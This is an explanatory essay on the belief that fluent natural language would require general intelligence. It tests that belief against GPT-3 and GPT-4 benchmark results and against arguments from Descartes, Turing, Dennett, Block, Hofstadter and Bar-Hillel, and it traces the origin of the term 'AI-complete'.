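# The belief that fluent natural language would require full general intelligence

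## What the belief says and how it can be tested

For decades, many philosophers, computer scientists and writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believed that a machine able to converse like an adult would have to match an adult in every other intellectual ability. They reasoned that a conversation can turn to any subject, so the machine would have to know what people know and be able to think about it. Computer scientists called problems that require general intelligence "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined, and language was their standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a machine with an adult's command of language would already be generally intelligent, or a very short step away.

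Programs could write fluent text before any had full general intelligence. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it, describes a test in which people read news articles of about 500 words and judged whether a person or a program had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, compared with 88% when the articles came from a deliberately weak version of the program. Yet GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

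The mismatch was still there three years later. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that people find simple, if tedious. One asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, which anyone can look up on a US government website. People got 92% of the questions right. GPT-4, OpenAI's newer program, got 15% right even with plugins that connected it to outside tools, and it got none of the hardest questions right. Yet GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam across 57 academic and professional subjects on which non-specialists score 34.5%.

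GPT-4 failed some GAIA questions because it lacked access to the web pages, files or pictures they required. Programs have also improved a great deal since. By late 2025, the best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8% on the 165 GAIA questions with published answers. Even so, machines wrote like people before they learned to do many of the things people find easy, an order that believers had ruled out.

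### How a program writes by predicting words

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of Germany is", to borrow the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), it should put most of its probability on "Berlin". The pieces are tokens: whole words, parts of words such as "ing", or punctuation marks. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

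$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Such a program writes by running in a loop. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and a simple routine picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities) and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through this procedure token by token. A chatbot uses only this procedure to write an essay.

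The probabilities come from training. Developers give the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each next token. They compare each prediction with the actual next token and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Developers have not yet trained it to be helpful, or even to answer questions.

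Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives two example prompts. The likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong", and the likely continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" is "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel, but the program performs the same operation in both cases. Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model, which only maps text to probabilities, from the larger systems built around it. In a follow-up note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he describes the bare model as "completely passive" until someone embeds it in such a system. In a chatbot, for example, an inner loop generates a reply, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the program's.

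A next-word predictor need not be shallow. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) distinguishes the task developers train a model on from what the model learns to do in performing it. To predict well, for instance, a model has to learn which earlier noun a pronoun refers to, even though nobody trains it specifically to do that. Most of the dispute over the belief is about how much else a model learns this way, which is an empirical question.

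### Fluency, general intelligence and agency

A machine is fluent when ordinary readers cannot reliably tell its text or conversation from a competent adult's. By that standard, GPT-3 came close to fluency, at least in short texts. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators choosing between a human text and a machine text identified the machine text 57.9% of the time when GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, wrote it and 49.9% of the time when GPT-3 did. They were about equally confident in both cases. They could not question the author, though, and a judge who can has a far better chance of detecting a machine, so a fluent article is a weaker achievement than a fluent long conversation.

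The definition leaves open whether the machine understands what it writes, and Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) explain why it should in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world and which draws on reasoning, knowledge and social sense. In people, language is separable from these other abilities. Patients with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, but some still play chess, do arithmetic and handle complicated social situations. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond to sentences have little or no activity during arithmetic and logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language, and they think people make this mistake because, until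 recently, everyone who spoke fluently was a person.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain circuits for language and thought in adults do not show that the two developed separately. Findings about brains also do not automatically apply to software, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats the separation as something to test inside the models themselves. But the distinction between language and thought does not depend on neuroscience. A program can use "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly and still fail to conclude that the semantics has improved when told that the syntax has.

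If fluency included understanding, the belief would be much harder to refute, because a defender could answer every failure by denying that the machine was really fluent. Some believers did mean understanding, and a defender may fairly say that many did, so it is worth checking whether each writer meant fluency alone or understanding as well.

General intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in machines, is the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Definitions vary, but most have two parts. The Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023 and which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes as a first step, requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and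 scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. GPT-5 earns full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing new long-term memories. Different weights would change the totals but not the gap between those two abilities.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome, though Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers still disagree about which capabilities make a system an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. One, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. That includes a thermostat, and it includes any chatbot if the user's typing counts as its surroundings, which makes the question of whether fluent machines are agents trivial. Kasirzadeh and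 Gabriel themselves hold that an agent must have a goal, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They rate the original ChatGPT, used as plain chat, as less autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because a person had to start each of ChatGPT's tasks and check the results, while Claude could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

General intelligence and agency also need separate definitions because, as *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds, several accounts of general intelligence include agency, treating intelligence as something a system shows by pursuing goals. On such an account, proving that fluent machines are generally intelligent would also prove, by definition, that they are agents. Definitions based on task performance avoid this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes them for not addressing autonomy,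 but that omission is useful here.

### What "AI-complete" borrows from mathematics

The phrase imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. One problem reduces to another if a solver for the second can be used to solve the first. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. It has no timetabling program, but it has one for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which means determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a set of logical conditions hold together. The school can reduce timetabling to SAT by creating a true-or-false variable for each pairing of an exam with a slot, then requiring that every exam gets a slot and that two exams with a student in common never get the same one. The SAT program finds values for the variables, and the school reads its timetable off them.

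The class NP contains, roughly, the yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it might take to find one. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. A fast SAT solver would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, as a primer in *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) explains. This is one reason researchers do not expect to find such a solver.

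"AI-complete" borrows the idea that solving one problem solves them all, but without the proofs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a quick procedure converts every other AI problem into it. But people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem is, according to *AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R.

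The natural way to translate a task into language is to describe it in English, give the description to the fluent machine and read its answer. This works if the machine replies with what a competent person would have worked out, but fails if the reply only sounds like something a competent person would say. The central question is which kind of reply a fluent machine will give, and the analogy with NP-completeness does not settle it.

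Two problems can both be very hard without a solver for one helping to solve the other. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises the possibility that writing poetry and solving NP-complete problems are incomparable, with no efficient way to turn a solver for either into a solver for the other.

### Three claims in one belief

People who called language AI-complete were usually asserting several things at once. Bostrom's sentence has two of them, joined by an "or".

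**The ordering claim** is that no machine will be fluent in natural language before machines are generally intelligent. It would be supported if broadly capable machines came first and fluent conversation arrived with them or later. One fluent machine without general intelligence would refute it. Faced with an apparent counterexample, a defender could deny that the machine is fluent or say that it is generally intelligent after all. Some researchers took the second position on GPT-4, writing that it showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Both replies can be checked if fluency and general intelligence are defined in advance.

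**The reduction claim** is that people could easily turn a fluent machine to any other intellectual task. This is the part of the belief that the NP analogy supports. Fluency could still come first, just as a SAT solver may exist for some time before anybody writes the translations. The claim would gain support if a fluent model, with instructions, a few examples or some light further training, did accounts, proofs and planning about as well as a competent adult. It would lose support if the model could not do whole families of tasks, or could learn them only through long training on those same tasks. The claim's weak point is the word "easily". If a model learns to plan after years of specialised work by thousands of engineers, that is poor evidence that planning came with language, even if the engineers started with a fluent model. Mahowald and colleagues found a similar pattern in the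 models they reviewed, where grammar came with word prediction alone but reasoning and other functional skills often needed extra training or outside software.

**The agency claim** is that a fluent machine would already be an agent with goals of its own. It is best tested on a base model or plain chatbot with no tools and no assigned objective. If the model steered towards the same outcome across many conversations, whatever users asked for, that would be evidence for the claim. It would be evidence against the claim if the model did nothing between messages and seemed to pursue whatever goal the latest prompt implied. The agents that developers later built out of language models show that fluency can be an ingredient of agency, but not that fluency brings agency with it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have very different agentic profiles depending on the tools and surroundings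 people give it.

A sensible person could hold one of these claims without the others. For example, Ines, who runs the correspondence department of an insurance company in 2015, might reject the ordering claim because she expects a program to write flawless letters before it can settle an insurance claim. She might still accept the reduction claim, thinking that her staff could then give the program some instructions and a folder of old cases and have it settling insurance claims within weeks, and doing any other desk job soon after. She is also sure that the program will not want anything. Her brother accepts only the ordering claim. He thinks that language is the hardest skill, that machines will master it last, and that a letter-writing program will be no use for anything else.

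### Which evidence bears on which claim

Measurements of capability can refute the ordering claim with a single machine that is fluent but lacks general intelligence. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns, a result is only as general as the set of tasks tested, and the party making the claim chooses the tasks. A test also measures memory if its answers were in the training text. GPT-3's developers found considerable possible overlap between their tests and the training text, though most scores barely changed when they removed the suspect questions. Testing the reduction claim requires knowing both the score and what further training the base model received before the test.

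Controlled experiments are the best way to establish that a machine is fluent. In a Turing test, for example, a judge converses by text and must say which partner is the machine. Such experiments cannot show much about abilities that the judges never tested. Deployed systems give the best view of agency, since people leave them running with real tools. But each one combines a model with further training, instructions and software, so it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour comes from fluency.

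Philosophical and technical arguments can expose a missing premise, such as the translation step above, but they cannot establish the order in which engineers will achieve fluent language and general intelligence. Expert forecasts give separate dates for language tasks and general AI, so they show whether researchers expected the two to arrive together, provided that the language question required fluency.

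Risk writers' publications from before 2018 are evidence of which claims they held and how firmly, whether or not those claims were true. Their later explanations are easier to read but less reliable, because people reconstruct their past reasoning knowing the outcome. Neither kind of text can prove by itself that the belief led these writers to overlook text predictors. A writer who never mentioned such programs may have thought that fluency required general intelligence, or may just have been paying attention to the game-playing systems in the news.

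## Philosophers' arguments that conversation tests the whole mind

The idea that conversation tests the whole mind is much older than computers. Most philosophers who developed it wanted to know whether a machine could think, and few tried to predict which abilities engineers would build first. Their arguments therefore need some adapting before they bear on the ordering, reduction and agency claims.

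### Descartes on machines and reason

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and gave two ways to tell them from real people. The first was conversation. He wrote that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it was hurt if touched in the right spot, but that it could never "reply to the sense of whatever was said in its presence", although people of very little intelligence can do this. Daniel Dennett quotes this translation in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. The second was range of action. Descartes argued that a machine might do some things better than people do but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it had been acting without understanding.

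His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Reason is an all-purpose instrument, so a being that has reason can respond suitably in any situation, including to any remark.
2. A machine acts only through its parts, and it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action.
3. For practical purposes, no machine could have enough arrangements to cover every situation in life.
4. Therefore no machine could reply suitably to whatever people say to it.

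Descartes' mistake was to think that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. A pocket calculator's circuits carry out one procedure for adding any numbers that fit the display, so it needs no separate part for 34 + 58. A language model similarly uses one fixed set of internal numbers to continue any text. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes the mistake to the clockwork machines Descartes knew. Nobody at the time could have taken seriously the idea of a million gears spinning millions of times a second.

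Descartes was right about machines that work the way he described, because a machine with a separate stored reply for every possible conversation would not fit in the universe.

Descartes's claim was also weaker than the belief that fluent language requires general intelligence. He held that no machine would converse, which doesn't imply anything about what else a machine could do if it did converse. To make conversation a test of thought, he would have needed to add that only thinking things can reply suitably to whatever people say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he would probably have accepted that. He seems to have expected his two tests to give the same result, but GPT-4 could chat about nearly anything and still failed at simple research errands.

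### Turing's game of question and answer

Descartes used conversation to argue that machines could not think, but Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, used it as a test that they might pass. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think, which Turing considered too meaningless to discuss, with the imitation game, the original Turing test. In this game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine together. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, and the person tries to help.

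Turing chose typed questions because they hide looks, voice and strength, which have nothing to do with thinking, and because he thought they could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, reduces the argument to three lines:

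1. An agent that passes the test gives sensible replies to whatever people say to it.
2. An agent that gives sensible replies to whatever people say to it is intelligent.
3. Therefore an agent that passes the test is intelligent.

The arguments support the belief about language only if "intelligent" means able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. The best reason for reading it that way is Turing's remark that questions can reach almost any field. But a question can bring up a field without testing anyone's ability in it. Turing's imaginary respondent declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. People often say this, so the interrogator learns nothing about whether the respondent could have written one. The respondent then takes about thirty seconds over a sum and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721, so the interrogator cannot tell how good its arithmetic is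 either. An interrogator who heard excuses on every subject would become suspicious, but a machine can pass by resembling an ordinary person, and ordinary people are bad at many things.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The date was wrong. Programs entered in contests around 2000 fell far short of this standard, and the language models that eventually reached it were far larger than he expected. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the prediction from the test, since an experimenter can change the five minutes and the 70% without changing the game, so the wrong date does not make the test a bad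 one.

Turing does not seem to have thought that language must come last. He offered the game as a sufficient but not necessary condition for intelligence, so an intelligent machine could still lose. Near the end of the paper, he asks which abilities engineers should start with. Some people favoured chess, he says, and others might prefer to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both, so he considered English a possible starting point.

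### Dennett's quick-probe assumption

Dennett defended the Turing test against philosophers who thought a machine could pass it too easily, mainly in his essay *Can Machines Think?* (1985). Turing meant the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", Dennett writes in a passage that Oscar Firschein quoted on an AI mailing list (*Turing Tests*, 1986). It was supposed to satisfy the sternest sceptic and end quarrels about definitions. Much later, in *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in.

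In the 1985 essay, Dennett also gives the clearest philosophical statement of the belief about language. His "quick-probe assumption" is that a machine could not win the imitation game unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

He illustrates it with a test for great cities. He suggests that a city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all of these attractions will almost certainly have much else that the visitor did not check, though the attractions themselves are not what makes it great.

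Conversation would work in the same way. One of Dennett's sample questions tells a joke and asks the machine to explain it. A genie grants an Irishman two wishes. The man asks for a pint of Guinness and finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks. When the genie asks about the second wish, he says he will have another one of these. A child can see what is funny about this, but only because the child knows about wishes, drinking, greed and waste. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about translation in 1960. The argument can be set out like this:

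1. The interrogator may ask about anything, and the machine's builders cannot know the questions in advance.
2. Replying well, even to simple questions, takes a great deal of knowledge and good sense about the world.
3. A machine with that much knowledge and good sense could use it for things other than conversation.
4. Therefore a machine that wins the game could do any number of other intelligent things.

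As a piece of sampling, this is sound. Shieber works out the statistics. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and that testers pass it only if it does so in more than three quarters of *k* conversations that they draw at random. Its chance of getting through by luck is then

$$\Pr[\text{pass by luck}] < e^{-k/16}$$

For a thousand conversations, this is about one in 10²⁷. But the testers sampled conversations, so the calculation supports a conclusion about other conversations, not about whether the machine could keep a company's books for a year. To conclude that it could, a defender must also assume that such abilities come with the ability to converse. In people they often do, which is why an employer can learn a lot from an interview.

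A sample also becomes less informative when somebody has prepared for it. Dennett noted that a small town in Montana could get onto his list of great cities by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a school. A visitor asks the pupils about eighteenth-century France, prime numbers and Mozart, and is very impressed by their answers, but the principal had expected these questions and the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. The post contrasts this with a machine built to track rats across a city. If that machine turned out to converse well, its conversation would be much stronger evidence of general ability, because nobody had prepared it for conversation.

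Language models are more like the pupils than like the rat-tracker, because conversation is close to the prediction task they are trained on. But the pupils studied only three subjects, while a language model's training text covers almost every subject that people write about. Preparation that broad starts to resemble an education, so the quick-probe assumption held up better than the school example suggests. GPT-4, for example, could write programs and translate as well as score highly on exams.

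Taken literally, then, the quick-probe assumption may well be true of language models. But "any number of other things" is a weak requirement, since a pocket calculator can do any number of sums. The ordering claim requires a system to do "most of the intellectual tasks that people can do", and GPT-4, which failed most of the GAIA questions, did not meet that standard. Someone who believes the quick-probe assumption can easily go from believing the weak version to believing the strong one, because in people the two go together.

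Dennett would probably have replied that GPT-4 had not taken the real test. Firschein reports that Dennett concluded the unrestricted test is plenty strong if people use it well, but that weakened versions are everywhere. In a foreword to Robert Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett calls the Loebner Prize, an annual contest whose committee he chaired for three years, a "truncated, dumbed down version". His complaint is reasonable, because an interrogator could have asked GPT-3 about cheese in the fridge.

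But the complaint raises a problem for the quick-probe assumption. An hour of typing cannot test abilities that take longer to show, such as learning a job over several months. A short conversation also would not reveal GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories. If the interrogator can set week-long assignments and check the results, the assumption becomes very safe, but the probe is no longer quick, and the interrogator is testing general intelligence directly instead of inferring it from conversation.

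### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the inference from conversation to thought by describing a machine that could converse perfectly without thinking. The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

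The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as Shieber notes, but Block gave the argument its full form:

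1. The look-up machine can reply sensibly to anything people type to it during the hour.
2. The look-up machine has no intelligence.
3. Therefore the ability to reply sensibly to anything does not guarantee intelligence.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. He says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from his play. Block allows that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its builders gave it general methods of learning and solving problems.

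Some critics deny that the look-up machine is as stupid as it seems. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody has to write the replies, because automatic rules could convert a program that models a human mind into a table giving the same answers. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. He assumes that a program can model a mind. He also counts the whole table as the thing that thinks, whereas Block looks at the simple process that searches it.

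*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings. If that is right, the machine does not converse as an intelligent person would. Block considers one question that might expose the machine, about the latest events in the Middle East. He answers that its programmers could make it imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has had no news for twenty-five years.

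Block's argument shows that passing the test does not logically entail having a mind. It does not show that anyone could build a machine that passes in this way. Block gives the arithmetic himself. By one estimate, English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With about a hundred sentences in an hour, the number of possible strings is

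$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests ways of shrinking it. The testers could restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree, so that those with the same opening share a single copy of it. They could also have the machine imitate a person who gets bored and changes the subject, and fill the gaps with tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that simulated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. But he concedes that these methods only postpone the explosion in size.

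Shieber replies that a table of memorised conversations becomes too large to store even when the conversations are short. A table that covers every conversation of a given length doubles in size with each extra bit of length. Shieber takes an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰. That is about 2⁶⁶⁴, so a table for conversations of 670 bits would not fit in the universe. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A machine that can reply sensibly to anything for even one minute must therefore be doing something other than looking up memorised conversations.

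Dennett took a similar line at a 1978 conference, where he responded to Block by proposing that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly by a method that avoids this kind of explosion. Block answered that Dennett had conceded the main point, since the definition now depended on how the machine works inside. That is a fair objection to the definition, but Turing need not have been defining anything. B. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that he needed to claim only that in the actual world, where nobody can build the table, machines that do well in the game think.

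The objection matters more to the philosophy of mind than to the belief about language. Language models are not look-up machines, since GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings and nobody wrote its replies in advance. More importantly, the look-up machine is a poor example of a fluent but narrow machine, because it can do anything Aunt Bertha could do by typing for an hour. If she could draft a contract or find a mistake in some accounts, so could the machine. People who take the reduction claim to be about useful ability can therefore accept everything Block says about thought without giving it up.

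### Hofstadter on chess

People had already been able to test this style of reasoning on chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis quotes the speculation in full in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

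The claim was that general intelligence would have to come before great chess, and it was accompanied by a claim about agency. The unstated argument seems to be that people play great chess by using flexible, abstract understanding that is not confined to chess, so a program would need the same general understanding to play as well.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, without any such understanding. For each legal move, it searched through its opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored each resulting position and made the move that led to the best score. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), while Kasparov could evaluate a few dozen. Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do.

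Davis, a computer scientist, already considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved" after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won. Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Kasparov's defeat the following year removed that evidence, but Davis had allowed for it and had said that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far wider abilities than one who cannot. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter dismisses Deep Blue's victory with "So what?" because it revealed nothing about how people play.

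Someone who held this belief in 1997 could reasonably say that language was different from chess, because Deep Blue's method needs a list of legal moves and a way of scoring positions, and conversation has neither. Engineers eventually produced fluent programs by training them to predict text, not by searching through possible conversations as Deep Blue searched through moves. The chess precedent gave no particular reason to expect that method, but it should still have made people less sure that a machine must acquire a human skill the way humans do.

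Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-4 could explain checkmate, discuss poetry and write a letter. Neither machine followed the order that people had predicted, but GPT-4's fluency came with many other abilities, which gives some support to the reduction claim. However, GPT-4 did not get bored, and would discuss chess for as long as the user liked.

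## Computer scientists' arguments that language needs general knowledge

Computer scientists came to a similar view of language by trying to make machines translate. When the first conference on machine translation met at MIT in June 1952, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person spending more than half his working time on the subject. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about three million dollars a year. Some groups thought they would soon have a working system. After visiting most of the American ones, Bar-Hillel wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that no machine working alone would translate as well as an experienced human, "not only in the near future but altogether".

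### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

The main argument, in Bar-Hillel's appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), depends on a very short story. A boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and the story ends with John very happy.

Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have different words for these, so a translator must choose. Anyone who knows English chooses the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by some arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

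Bar-Hillel argued that having the program look at more of the surrounding words would not solve the problem. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had argued that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can decide what it means. Bar-Hillel thought this was true of intelligent readers, because writers write for them, but that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to computers. Readers of the story know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, but the story never mentions these sizes, so a program could not learn them by reading it.

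A second pair of sentences in the same paper makes the point better. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is for writing. In "The inkstand was in the pen", it is a playpen. Suppose a program treats "inkstand" as a sign that the text is about writing. It will get the first sentence right and, for the same reason, get the second one wrong. The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so no method that only counts neighbouring words can tell them apart. (Winograd schemas, a later test for AI systems, use pairs of sentences on much the same principle.)

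Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that other sentences would depend on other facts, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. He called this idea "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would.

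Most of Bar-Hillel's argument has held up. Good translation does depend on facts that the text leaves out, and nobody can list them in advance. The last step is weak because he assumed that people would have to put the encyclopedia into the machine. Language models pick up a great deal of general knowledge by predicting text, without anyone listing the facts for them.

Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this exception. In his comments on the MIT group, he wrote that he did not believe machines would ever translate well consistently unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". A program that learns is an imaginable program, so this remark is hard to reconcile with his claim about the pen, and he did not follow it up. By 1962, he was writing that the quality of fully autonomous translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators, even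 for scientific texts. He described people who shared this view as a small but growing minority. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, called Bar-Hillel's critique too well known to need repeating and agreed with its main outlines.

Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need general knowledge to translate as well as a person. This is narrower than the belief that fluent language requires general intelligence, because he did not say that a machine with this knowledge could also do a person's other work.

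Bar-Hillel also distinguished smooth writing from correct translation. Some groups, realising that they could not have perfect output, wanted programs that always printed a single smooth text with perhaps a 95% chance of being right. Such a program could print the most frequent English equivalent wherever it could not settle which meaning a word had. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because it would produce poor work "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and readers might act on a wrong translation when nothing in the prose warned them. He preferred clumsy output that left the unresolved choices to a human editor. He doubted that anybody could yet build a program that wrote so smoothly, but he could easily imagine one that did so without knowing what it was talking about. His paper therefore gives the ordering claim very little support under the definition of fluency used here, which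 does not require understanding.

### Where the term "AI-complete" came from

Bar-Hillel had no name for problems of this kind. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), says that Fanya Montalvo proposed the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, but he cites a Wikipedia article for this. The attribution may well be right, but it is second-hand and seems to go back to a 1988 conference paper by John Mallery about using computers to think about foreign policy.

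Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*, contains an early use of the term "AI-complete". Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem and explained that anyone who could solve one AI problem could solve all the others. This is the full analogy with NP-completeness, and it does not treat language as a special case.

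Most people met the definition of "AI-complete" in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that Eric Raymond edited. Yampolskiy quotes the entry from 1991, and the 1993 edition has the same wording. A problem is AI-complete if solving it presupposes a solution to the "strong AI problem", which means building a human-level intelligence. Such a problem is, "in other words, just too hard". The entry's two examples are a system that sees as well as a person and one that can "understand and speak a natural language as well as a human", so this version of the claim is about understanding as well as fluency.

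The entry also gives the reason that, as of 1991, every attempt at vision and language had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require, even though they may look like separate modules. The 1993, 1996 and 2003 editions of the Jargon File repeat the sentence with the year updated. The summary was fair each time, but those failures were evidence only about the methods people had tried, and nobody had yet trained a very large neural network on a large part of the web.

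The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He uses this definition in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that he revised over several editions. For language, the goal is a program that uses a human language as competently as a native speaker. Shapiro reasons that people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and that research has shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He concludes that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system."

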